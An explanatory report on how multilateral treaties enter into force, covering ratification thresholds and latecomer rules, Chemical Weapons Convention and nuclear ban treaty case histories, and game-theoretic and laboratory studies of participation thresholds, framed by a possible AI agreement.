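# When arms and technology treaties take effect: entry-into-force conditions, provisional application and interim bodies, and what they mean for an AI agreement

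## What has to happen before a signed treaty binds anyone?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and a multilateral treaty is one among many states. Signing a treaty usually does not yet oblige a state to carry out its terms. The state must also ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound by it, and enough states, or particular states, must ratify to meet a condition set in the treaty's text. The treaty then enters into force, which means it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it.

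A treaty can take years to enter into force after states sign it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on how states make treaties. It was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would face the same delay, and its drafters would have to decide which states, and how many, must ratify it before it enters into force.

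### From adopted text to binding treaty

Negotiations end with adoption, the act that settles the wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped to draw up the text. At an international conference, it instead requires a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The negotiators also name a depositary, the government or official that receives ratifications and announces when the conditions for entry into force have been met. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties, according to the *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide by the UN's treaty lawyers.

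The treaty then opens for signature. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign on their own authority; anyone else needs a document known as full powers. The signature is normally a "simple" one, subject to later ratification. It signals that the state intends to join and brings a limited duty not to undermine the treaty in the meantime, but no positive obligations. Some treaties allow a state to bind itself by signature alone, which is common in bilateral treaties but rare in multilateral ones.

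Domestic approval comes next. Lawyers use the word "ratification" for two different acts, which causes confusion. A parliament may vote to ratify a treaty under the national constitution, but that vote has no effect on other states until the government signs an instrument of ratification and delivers it to the depositary. When the UN Secretary-General is the depositary, the instrument takes effect only when it is deposited at UN headquarters in New York.

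Ireland's path into the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the Prohibition Treaty) shows both acts. Ireland signed on 20 September 2017. Its parliament then passed the *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act 2019*, published in the Irish Statute Book, and let the foreign minister choose when the law would take effect, so that the government could time it to match the international step. Ireland deposited its ratification on 6 August 2020, and the Secretary-General informed the other states in a short notice, titled in French *Traité sur l'interdiction des armes nucléaires* (2020). The process took nearly three years from signature, even though Ireland was willing to join. There is generally no deadline for ratifying after signature. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, an overview by a non-profit group working on nuclear risks, lists 26 states that have signed the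 treaty without ratifying it.

A state that never signed can usually join in one step by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. "Acceptance" and "approval" are other names for the same consent to be bound.

Most modern treaties take effect only after a waiting period that follows the last necessary deposit. In the examples in the United Nations' drafting handbook, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), this period ranges from thirty days to twelve months. States use the time to put national laws in place, and the depositary uses it to notify them of the date. Until then, a state that has ratified is what the Vienna Convention calls a "contracting State". It becomes a "party" once the treaty is in force for it.

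### Article 24, paragraph by paragraph

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention sets out the rules on entry into force in four short paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that its text specifies or the negotiating states agree. The International Law Commission, the body of jurists that prepared the Convention, included a further presumption in its 1962 draft. If a treaty fixed a date for depositing ratifications but none for its own entry into force, it would enter into force on the deposit date. The commentary to the Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* records that the jurists later dropped this presumption because they doubted that negotiators always intended that result.

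Under the default rule in paragraph 2, a treaty whose drafters left the question open enters into force only when every negotiating state, meaning every state that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, has consented to be bound. The International Law Commission considered this the only general presumption that existing practice justified. The rule is severe because it gives every negotiator a veto, even one that has lost interest. Unanimity can work in a small group, and the six founders of the European Economic Community wrote a similar rule into their 1957 treaty. Drafters avoid it for larger groups. According to the United Nations handbook on final clauses, the default has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve.

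The Prohibition Treaty shows how hard the default rule is to meet. Leonetti's *A new chapter for nuclear disarmament* reports that 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. By November 2026 only 101 states had signed or joined it, according to *The status of the TPNW* by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a research project that tracks the treaty. Under the default rule, the treaty would still not be in force even if every signatory had ratified it.

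Paragraph 3 covers states that consent after the treaty has come into force. The treaty binds them from the date of their consent unless the text provides otherwise. The text often does, usually by giving them the same waiting period as the first group. The Commission considered making such an interval a general rule but left it to negotiators because treaties differ so much. The International Labour Organization (ILO) guide *Final provisions of Conventions* distinguishes "objective" entry into force, when the treaty itself starts, from "subjective" entry into force, when it starts for a particular state. Even when a treaty is in force, states that have not consented to it have no obligations under it.

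Under paragraph 4, the last paragraph, a treaty's clauses on consent, entry into force, reservations and the depositary's work apply from the time the text is adopted. If the clause on entry into force had no legal effect until the treaty was in force, it could never bring the treaty into force. States added this paragraph at the Vienna conference; it was not in the Commission's 1966 draft.

Under Article 55, a treaty stays in force even if withdrawals later leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise.

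### The Prohibition Treaty, date by date

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Under Article 15, it enters into force 90 days after the fiftieth state deposits its ratification or accession. The dates below come from the depositary's status record for the treaty, except the last, which is calculated by adding 90 days to the date of Benin's deposit.

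| Date | Event | What changed in law |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2017 | A UN conference adopts the text | The wording becomes final, and the clauses on joining and on entry into force begin to operate. No state is yet under the ban. |
| 20 September 2017 | The treaty opens for signature; fifty states sign and three of them ratify the same day | Signatories take on the interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The three that ratified become contracting states. |
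| 24 October 2020 | Honduras deposits the fiftieth ratification | The condition is met and the 90 days begin. The ban still binds nobody. |
| 22 January 2021 | Entry into force | The ban binds fifty states, and the treaty's deadlines start to run. |
| 11 March 2021 | Ninety days after Benin's deposit | The ban binds Benin, the first latecomer. |

Fifty states signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on the first day, which happened to be the number that had to consent to be bound before it could take effect. Had signatures counted as consent, the ban would have taken effect in December 2017. Ratification took about three years longer, and Honduras, the fiftieth state to deposit its consent, had signed on the first day. Guyana, the Holy See and Thailand signed and ratified on the same day, then spent three years and four months as contracting states to a treaty that was not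 yet in force. Two of the fifty, the Cook Islands and Niue, joined by accession without having signed.

The deposit of 24 October 2020 set the date on which the ban would enter into force, as Kimball (2020) reported in *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force*. It did not itself impose any of the ban's obligations. The Secretary-General notified states two days later.

From 22 January 2021, each of the fifty states had 30 days to declare whether it had, or had ever had, nuclear weapons. Any without a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, had 180 days to start negotiating one and 18 months to bring it into force. The Secretary-General had a year to convene the first meeting of the parties.

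Benin's ratification of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) shows why drafters write a separate rule for latecomers. Benin deposited its ratification on 11 December 2020, after the fiftieth state but before the treaty entered into force. When the UN Secretariat registered the treaty on the day it entered into force, it listed fifty participants, not including Benin. Article 15 gives every state that deposits after the fiftieth its own 90-day waiting period, so Benin's obligations, and the deadlines attached to them, began seven weeks after those of the first fifty states.

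None of these dates changed the legal obligations of nuclear-armed states. A treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor notes that no nuclear-armed state has joined this one.

### Why drafters want a condition at all

Article 24 allows negotiators to let a treaty enter into force once any two states have ratified it. The 1956 supplementary convention against slavery required two ratifications, as ILO labour conventions normally do. A low threshold suits obligations that are worth carrying out whatever other states do.

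Other treaties are bargains, so their drafters set stricter conditions. A participation threshold requires a minimum number of ratifications, such as fifty for the Prohibition Treaty or sixty for the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. A named-state condition requires particular states to ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. A weighted condition requires the ratifying states to account together for a set share of some activity. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including enough industrialised countries to cover 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

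Reciprocity explains much of this. A state accepts limits because others accept them too, and it wants some assurance that the others will join. Commodity agreements are a clear example. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 could enter into force definitively only with at least five exporting countries that had 80 per cent of listed exports, and with importers that had 60 per cent of listed imports. If only exporters or only importers had joined, they would have had no one on the other side to exchange concessions with.

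Some treaties also set a ratification threshold to secure enough funding. A treaty with inspectors, a secretariat or regular meetings needs members to pay for them, and a smaller membership means a larger bill for each. A 1984 protocol to the European convention on air pollution required ratification by nineteen states within the region its monitoring programme covered. Those states' combined assessment rates, the shares they pay of the UN budget, also had to exceed 40 per cent. The United States and Canada ratified early, but their ratifications did not count because both countries lay outside that region. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology could not start until twenty-four states had ratified its founding treaty and then satisfied themselves that there was enough money.

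In arms control, the strongest motive for setting conditions is probably the fear of being bound while a rival is free. A party must perform the treaty in good faith even if its rival stays outside. Without a condition, the state that ratifies first takes that risk, so each has a reason to wait for the other. A named-state condition removes the risk because one state's ratification takes effect only if its rival also ratifies. Requiring only a certain number of ratifications gives weaker protection, because other countries can supply them. According to the United Nations handbook, stricter conditions have the benefit of bringing in, from the outset, the states with the largest interests, the main funders and those crucial to carrying the treaty out, but they normally delay entry into force.

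The drafters of the Prohibition Treaty made the opposite choice. They required ratification by any fifty states, so no nuclear-armed state could hold the treaty up, and it took effect without any of them. The choice was easier for this group than it would be for most arms-control negotiators, because the fifty states had no nuclear arsenals to give up while others kept theirs.

States that want to act before a treaty enters into force have three legal means of doing so. They can agree to apply all or part of it provisionally, as Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows. They can rely on the interim duty in Article 18, which obliges signatories not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. And they can set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that gets the treaty's organisation ready. The Prohibition Treaty has no clause on provisional application and never had a preparatory commission,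 so only the interim duty applied between September 2017 and January 2021.

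## How many ratifications should a treaty need?

The drafters of the Prohibition Treaty chose fifty ratifications, but no rule of treaty law favours that number. The six arms treaties below required between 22 and 65. The last row adds a treaty from outside arms control, the 2023 agreement on marine life in the high seas, which are waters that belong to no state. The final column gives the number of months from opening for signature to entry into force, rounded to the nearest half month.

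| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Waiting period | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22, including the depositaries | None | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 35.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 | 180 days, and no start within two years of opening | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51.5 |
| Mine Ban Convention | 40 | Until the first day of the sixth month after the month of the last deposit | 3 December 1997 | 1 March 1999 | 15 |
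| Cluster Munitions Convention | 30 | Same as the Mine Ban Convention | 3 December 2008 | 1 August 2010 | 20 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 50 | 90 days | 3 June 2013 | 24 December 2014 | 18.5 |
| Prohibition Treaty | 50 | 90 days | 20 September 2017 | 22 January 2021 | 40 |
| High seas agreement | 60 | 120 days | 20 September 2023 | 17 January 2026 | 28 |

The size of the threshold explains little of the delay. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, had the same threshold and waiting period as the Prohibition Treaty but entered into force in less than half the time because states ratified it faster. The Mine Ban Convention collected its forty ratifications in nine and a half months, more than four a month, while the Prohibition Treaty averaged fewer than one and a half. Waiting periods can also make up much of the delay, as they did for five and a half of the Mine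 Ban Convention's fifteen months.

The Biological Weapons Convention had the lowest threshold, 22 ratifications, but still took almost three years to enter into force. The international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov notes that the 22 had to include the depositary governments (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union). All three deposited their ratifications on the day the convention entered into force, so the low threshold did not speed up the process.

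Drafters also decide which acts count. The Mine Ban Treaty counts accessions towards its forty (Irish Department of Foreign Affairs treaty series, 2000), and so does the Cluster Munitions Convention (United Nations text). The Arms Trade Treaty's clause mentions only ratification, acceptance and approval (United Nations, *Arms Trade Treaty*, the depositary's notice of its entry into force, 2014), so a state had to sign that treaty before it could help bring it into force. Under that wording, the two states that acceded to the Prohibition Treaty would not have counted towards its fifty.

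### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its fixed date

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to give up chemical weapons and destroy any they have. It also created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under its entry-into-force clause, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Article XXI Entry Into Force*, the convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. Russia and the United States held the largest stockpiles, but neither could block the convention's entry into force by declining to ratify, because the clause didn't require ratification by any particular state.

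The two-year minimum left time for a preparatory commission to build the inspectorate. It did not delay entry into force, because ratifications came in slowly. The director of the US arms control agency had predicted entry into force in 1995, but the 65th state ratified only on 31 October 1996, which set the start date at 29 April 1997.

From then on, every government knew that the convention would take effect on 29 April and that none could change the date. A state that had not joined by then could not belong to the OPCW, and the Arms Control Association's *Administration, Senate Opposition Draw Battle Lines Over CWC* warned that the United States would have no part in decisions during the first critical months. States outside the convention also faced restrictions on trade in chemicals. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet by the Stockholm International Peace Research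 Institute (SIPRI), explains that late joiners would have less time to destroy their weapons, because the ten-year limit ran from the convention's entry into force regardless of when a state joined.

Many governments seem to have hurried to ratify before the treaty took effect. SIPRI counted 74 ratifications on 15 April 1997, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia and Iran Join CWC; Membership Total Reaches 104* reports 87 by 29 April. Thirteen states therefore ratified in the last two weeks, compared with nine in the five and a half months before. Some of the thirteen may have been responding to the US decision more than to the approaching date. China deposited its ratification on 25 April, the day after the US Senate voted. The totals alone don't show which motive mattered more.

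### Did the date produce the American vote?

President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. It made no progress there for almost three years, and an attempt to bring it to a vote in September 1996 failed after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, wrote to the majority leader expressing reservations. On 24 April 1997, five days before the convention was due to take effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26.

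*U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997) gives the fullest account of what changed. Parachini had chaired a coalition of groups running public education on the treaty. After the failure in September, officials discussed recalling the Senate for a special session after the election, which no president had done since the 1860s. They decided it would not work, but the idea showed how urgent the date had become. In mid-December the administration approved a plan to win the vote before the convention took effect. Supporters then cited that date in debate. One argument in the Congressional Record was that "hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales" would be lost if the Senate said no.

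Opponents attacked the deadline. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called it "artificial" because the United States could ratify at any time after 29 April. That was legally correct, but opponents are unlikely to have argued the point unless they thought the deadline was influencing senators.

Several other things had changed since September, though. The election was over, and Parachini thinks some Republicans who voted yes in 1997 could hardly have given Clinton a victory before it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, let the treaty out of committee only after the administration agreed to fold independent foreign policy agencies into the State Department. The resolution of approval carried 28 conditions (Clinton 1997, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*), which let doubters say they had improved the terms. In the last days, Dole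 and the majority leader, Trent Lott, both endorsed the treaty.

Those endorsements probably decided the result. Approval needed two-thirds of the Senate, so eight changed votes would have defeated the treaty. Before Dole spoke, supporters had counted 15 to 20 undecided Republicans. The 26 senators who voted no were all Republicans, and they faced the same deadline as the 29 Republicans who voted yes.

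The date therefore explains the timing of the Senate's vote better than its outcome. It gave the White House a reason to meet Helms's demands that spring instead of waiting another year. Parachini lists it as one of nine factors. He also predicted trouble for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which had no fixed start date and no penalty for joining late, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999. That comparison supports his view only weakly, because the convention had two other advantages that the test-ban treaty lacked. Republican presidents had negotiated it, and a large industry lobbied for it.

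### Why Russia missed the date and joined anyway

The deadline helped to bring about a vote in the US Senate but not in Russia's parliament, which faced the same date and penalties. RFE/RL (1997) reported that the lower house, the Duma, postponed ratification on 25 April 1997, the day after the Senate vote, because of "very difficult economic conditions". President Yeltsin had submitted the convention only in March, and officials put the cost of destroying Russia's stockpile at $5 billion to $6 billion.

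Six months later the Duma approved the convention by 288 votes to 75. By then the government could point to the disadvantages of staying out. In a letter to the deputies, published as the OPCW's *Address by the President of the Russian Federation to the State Duma* (1997), Yeltsin argued that Russia would have to destroy its ageing weapons in any case. If it stayed out, it would do so alone and under economic sanctions, but as a member it could influence how the destruction timetable applied to it. A deputy foreign minister repeated the warning about sanctions on the day of the vote, according to RFE/RL (1997). The foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, also argued that Russia could not avoid the cost of destroying the weapons, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Ratifies CWC* (1997).

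Money probably determined the timing. The Duma had delayed because it doubted that Russia could pay, and when it approved ratification in October it recorded the government's pledge that foreign aid would cover about a fifth of the cost. The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Italy and the European Union had indicated they would help, and the United States had already allocated more than $190 million. If the Duma was also trying to ratify in time for the OPCW's conference of 1 to 5 December, which was expected to discuss who should pay for inspections, it acted a few days too late. Russia deposited its ratification on 5 November and, because late joiners had to wait 30 days, could vote only on the conference's last day. No Russians had yet been hired as inspectors, and unless a neighbour gave up its place, Russia had to wait until May 1998 for a chance at a seat on the governing council.

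Still, the argument about sanctions and lost influence could be made only because the convention had taken effect without Russia. If the text had required Russian ratification, the Duma's postponement in April would have delayed the convention for everyone, and Russia would have lost nothing by staying out. Arms Control Today's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* reports that Russia finished destroying its declared 39,967 tonnes in September 2017. That was more than five years after the latest date the convention allowed.

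The drafters took a risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification* argues that the convention needed the United States for its success and legitimacy. A different vote in the Senate could have left the OPCW inspecting mostly states with no chemical weapons, and would have made it much easier for the Duma to justify staying out. The penalties also did not persuade every state to join. Egypt, Iraq, Israel and Syria were outside the convention in November 1997, and Syria joined only in 2013, under threat of military strikes.

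### Treaties that start without the states that matter most

The Mine Ban Convention also took effect without the most important military powers. The Arms Control Association's *Fortieth Ratification Sets Clock for Ottawa Treaty's Entry Into Force* reported in 1998 that China, Russia and the United States, all still using landmines, were not expected to sign. The United States promised to sign by 2006 if it could find and field suitable alternatives to landmines. None of the three has joined. The convention has no trade penalties and no governing council seats to lose, so a state loses little by staying out.

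The clearest case is the Prohibition Treaty, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's 2026 report estimates that these states had 9,745 warheads available for military use at the start of the year, 473 more than in 2017, when the treaty was adopted. The number has risen every year since. The world total, which includes retired warheads, fell by 144 during 2025, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some of their retired ones.

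Critics conclude that such a treaty binds only states that had nothing to give up. The Monitor's own figures support them. It found 43 states whose conduct in 2025 conflicted with the treaty's prohibitions, and all were outside the treaty.

Defenders reply that the treaty is meant to change what governments regard as acceptable, which takes time. They argue that each state that joins adds to the political pressure on those that keep nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. A joining state also promises never to acquire such weapons, which matters if its security later worsens. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor adds that the treaty's membership has lately grown much as that of the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did at the same age.

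This comparison makes the Prohibition Treaty look better than it should. The two older treaties could not take effect until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had ratified them, so both bound leading military powers from the start. Major powers do sometimes join late, as France and China did when they acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 22 years after it took effect. But that treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, so they did not have to disarm before joining.

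The Geneva Protocol of 1925 offers better evidence for the defenders. It banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and it had no inspections or sanctions. Several major parties reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the United States did not ratify until 1975. SIPRI still credits it with "great moral authority" and with restraining both the use of chemical weapons and preparations for it. Apart from Japan's operations in China, armies did not use chemical weapons in the Second World War. But fear of retaliation could explain that just as well. Two parties to the Protocol, Italy in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s, used gas against enemies who could not retaliate with it.

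The evidence that the Prohibition Treaty is building a norm mostly shows support for the treaty, not changes in behaviour. The Monitor counts 140 states as supporters, including all 54 in Africa, based on membership and on votes in the UN General Assembly. But it also reports that many of the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons have taken a larger part in nuclear exercises and operations since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that debate about acquiring nuclear weapons has intensified in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. Norwegian People's Aid, which publishes the Monitor, measures states' conduct against the treaty and wants every state to join, so these findings are contrary to what it hopes for. The treaty may still have had some effect, since arsenals might have grown faster without it. But five years after it entered into force, no nuclear-armed state appears to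 have changed its policy because of it.

### What a low or a high number costs

A treaty that requires few ratifications can start sooner, but with fewer members to pay for it. This hardly matters for the Mine Ban Convention, which has no inspectorate. Its main running costs are meetings, and the states that attend, including non-members, share these costs according to the UN's scale of contributions. The OPCW, by contrast, had to employ inspectors. At the time, the United States paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget, so if the OPCW had used a similar scale without the United States as a member, every other member's bill would have been at least a third higher.

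A treaty's legitimacy depends only partly on how many states ratify it. Sixty-five ratifications amounted to about a third of the world's states in 1997, and fifty amount to about a quarter today. If a treaty takes effect with so few, critics can complain that a minority wrote the rules. Requiring more ratifications would address that complaint but wouldn't determine which states join. The Prohibition Treaty had 74 parties at the end of 2025, but none of them had nuclear warheads.

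Requiring many ratifications mainly delays a treaty, and the delay mostly hurts the states that are willing to join. If the Prohibition Treaty had required eighty ratifications, it would still not have been in force more than eight years after it opened for signature, even for the states that had ratified it.

A high threshold also delays the point at which staying out begins to harm a state. On 15 April 1997, 74 states had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the convention had required 75 ratifications instead of 65, the US Senate would have had no entry-into-force deadline to meet that month. The waiting period between the last required ratification and entry into force also mattered. The 65th ratification came days before a US presidential election. If the convention had taken effect at once, as the Biological Weapons Convention did, the United States would have been outside it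 before the new Senate met.

For a treaty that can penalise outsiders, requiring a moderate number of ratifications followed by a long wait therefore looks better than requiring a high number. The wait gives reluctant governments a known date and enough time to act on it. Where states lose little by staying out, as with landmines and nuclear weapons, the same design brings the treaty into force quickly but gives the missing states little reason to join.

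## Why would states agree to wait for one another?

States can have a reason to stay outside an environmental treaty, because they still get cleaner air when others cut pollution and they avoid the cost of cutting their own. Economists call this free riding and have studied it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A participation threshold lets a state promise restraint on condition that enough others do the same, and under some assumptions this is enough to stop free riding altogether.

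### Ten states without a threshold

Suppose ten identical states are considering a limit on some harmful activity. When a state accepts the limit, it gives up 3.5, and each of the ten states, itself included, gains 1. A state that acted alone would be 2.5 worse off, so none does. If all ten acted, each would gain 10 and give up 3.5, making it 6.5 better off.

Suppose some of them form a treaty. The members decide together and carry out the limit only if that leaves them better off as a group. The states outside do nothing. The table shows what each state gets if the members carry out the limit.

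| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Three members would each lose 0.5 by acting, so a treaty of three would do nothing. Four members would each gain 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5, so all four stay. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining, but it gets 4 by staying out, so it doesn't join. The treaty therefore ends up with four members, and the ten states together get 26 out of a possible 65.

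The example follows the model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998). The stable number of members is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit that one state's restraint brings to each state, rounded up to the next whole number. Here, 3.5 divided by 1 is 3.5, which rounds up to four.

In this model, treaties attract wide membership mainly where there is little to gain. If restraint cost 1.5, restraint by all ten states would be worth 85 in total, but the treaty would settle at two members. Two states could profit by acting together, so the other eight could safely leave restraint to them. If restraint cost 8.5, nine states would join, but restraint by all ten would be worth 15 in total. Barrett (1994) had already found that agreements without an outside enforcer can do little when many countries share a resource.

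### Waiting for all ten

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, added a participation threshold and let the states choose it. In their three-stage game, the states agree on the threshold, then each decides whether to join, and finally each decides how much to restrain itself. Solving such a game means starting with the last stage and working backwards.

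In the last stage, the members carry out the limit if the treaty is in force, and nobody else does. Suppose the threshold is ten. Every state is then pivotal, meaning that the treaty enters into force with its ratification and fails without it. A state that expects the other nine to ratify gets 6.5 by joining and 0 by refusing. If the other nine were going to act anyway, it would stay out and get 9, but under the threshold they don't act unless it joins.

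Ratifying early carries no risk either. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) treats ratification as a conditional commitment that binds no one if too few states ratify. With a threshold of ten, a state that ratifies ends up with either 6.5 or 0, never less than it would have had by refusing. The treaty may still fail, because if two states refuse, neither can bring it into force by changing its mind alone, so both may keep refusing.

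With a threshold of nine, nine states get 5.5 each and the one that stays out gets 9, an average of 5.85. A state that doesn't know whether it would be the outsider should therefore prefer a threshold of ten, which gives it 6.5 for certain.

This assumes that all ten states are willing to join. If one never will, a threshold of ten keeps the treaty from taking effect, and every state gets 0. With a threshold of nine, the treaty can take effect, but only if all nine willing states join. Each of them gets 0 by refusing and 5.5 by joining, which is nine benefits of 1 minus the 3.5 burden of joining. The outsider gets 9 because it receives the same benefits without the burden.

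Carraro and colleagues point out that all countries often agree on a threshold even when some of them do not intend to sign. The example helps to explain why. The state that refused does best, and it gets 9 with a threshold of nine but at most 4 without one, so it has good reason to agree to the threshold.

Setting the threshold too high does much more harm than setting it too low. If drafters choose nine when all ten states are willing, one state free rides and the total falls from 65 to 58.5. But if only nine are willing and the threshold is ten, the treaty does not take effect and the total falls from 58.5 to 0.

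### Would nine states really give up?

A threshold of ten works only if each state believes the others will stick to it. Suppose nine states have ratified and the tenth refuses. The nine can let the treaty fail and get 0 each, or they can make a new one without the holdout and get 5.5 each. A holdout that expects a new treaty will refuse, because it would get 9 by staying out and 6.5 by ratifying the original.

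Barrett builds this objection into his model. He counts a threat as credible only if the states that must carry it out would not gain by agreeing to drop it. With the payoffs in the example, no group larger than four passes that test, so a threshold could only confirm the treaty of four that would have formed anyway. Carraro and colleagues reach a more hopeful result because their model binds states to the threshold they chose.

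Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, partly defends the threat. States that carry on without the holdout face free riding among themselves, and earlier models suggest that only a few would stay in the treaty. In the example, the holdout might then be outside a treaty of four and get 4, instead of the 9 it hoped for or the 6.5 it would have got by ratifying. But this defence works only if holdouts look that far ahead, and if the nine don't protect their new treaty with a threshold of its own.

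A planned fallback brings the same difficulty. In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Wichardt compares a rule requiring everyone to take part, one requiring only some, and one that requires everyone at first but accepts fewer if that fails. He describes the rule requiring everyone as the most effective once established. If the ten states agreed in writing to fall back to nine members, each government would know in advance that it might get 9 by refusing.

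Putting the threshold in the treaty text makes the threat more credible, because changing the threshold takes another negotiation. But a credible threat can still fail to persuade, as it has with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which holdouts have kept out of force for thirty years.

### When nobody knows who is willing

Negotiators rarely know which states will ratify. In Kohnz's model, each state learns how much restraint would cost it only after the negotiators have fixed the ratification threshold, and it decides whether to ratify without knowing the others' costs. If even the states with high costs would gain from universal restraint, the best threshold is generally ratification by every state. If high-cost states would lose even under universal restraint, they never ratify, and the best threshold is the lowest one at which the willing states still have a reason to join.

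Kohnz's formula fits the ten-state example. Suppose that each state has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to join, with a cost of 3.5, and a 10 per cent chance of never joining. With a threshold of ten, the treaty enters into force only if all ten states are willing, which has a 35 per cent chance of happening. A threshold of nine raises the chance to 74 per cent. A threshold of eight would raise it to 93 per cent if every willing state ratified, but not all of them would.

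A willing state has to weigh two possibilities. If the treaty would enter into force without it, ratifying leaves it 2.5 worse off, because it loses 3.5 and gains only 1 from its own restraint. If the treaty can't enter into force without it, ratifying brings it the whole gain from having a treaty.

- With a threshold of eight, there is a 77 per cent chance that the treaty does not need this state and a 17 per cent chance that the state is pivotal and gains 4.5. The expected loss is 1.9 and the expected gain 0.8, so it stays out. Every other willing state makes the same calculation, and the treaty fails.
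- With a threshold of nine, each of the two chances is 39 per cent, and a pivotal state gains 5.5. The expected loss is 1.0 and the expected gain 2.1, so it ratifies.

These figures assume that all states decide at the same moment. In practice, states ratify one after another and can see which states have already done so. Kohnz finds that this lowers the expected benefit when some states will never join, because willing states can hold back and hope that others fill the quota.

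With a threshold of nine, the first state in line can hold back and rely on the other nine. There is a 39 per cent chance that all nine are willing, which would give the first state 9, so holding back is worth about 3.5 on average. If it ratified, the second state would hold back instead, and the first could expect only about 2.4. The first state therefore waits, and the treaty's chance of entering into force drops from 74 to 39 per cent, hardly better than with a threshold of ten.

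The model probably overstates the damage because it gives each state only one chance to ratify. A real government that has held back can ratify later, once it sees that the treaty needs its ratification. Waiting may therefore delay treaties more often than it prevents them from taking effect.

### What players did in the laboratory

*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) tested the theory on 72 people in twelve groups of six. Each group played 20 rounds. Each round began with a 60-second vote on how many members a coalition would need. Players could see one another's votes and change their own, and the number with the most votes won. Each player then decided whether to join, knowing how many others had joined, refused or not yet chosen, so players could tell when their own choice would decide whether the coalition formed. If enough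 joined, every member had to contribute to a fund that benefited all six players.

In half the groups, every contribution added to the fund's benefits, so the group earned most if all six players joined. With equal payoffs, each player earned 10 if no coalition formed and 27 if everyone joined. These groups behaved much as the theory predicts. They chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six players joined in 82 of those 86. Total earnings reached 87.5 per cent of the maximum.

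Three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no threshold had reached between 22 and 60.5 per cent. That suggests the threshold helped a good deal, but McEvoy and colleagues did not run their own groups without the vote, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

In the other half of the groups, contributions after the third added nothing, so the group earned most if three players joined and three stayed out. With equal payoffs, each member then earned 13.5 and each outsider 23.5. Under the rule, a coalition of any size formed in only 57 of these groups' 120 rounds, and only 28 of those coalitions had the efficient size of three. These groups captured about a third of the possible gain over having no coalition, while the groups that needed everyone captured about four fifths.

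Much of the failure was deliberate. Groups chose a threshold of three in 59 rounds, but the coalition did not form in 31 of them. In 18 of those 31, the pivotal player who refused to join had voted for a threshold of three. By refusing, that player received a payoff of 10 instead of 13.5.

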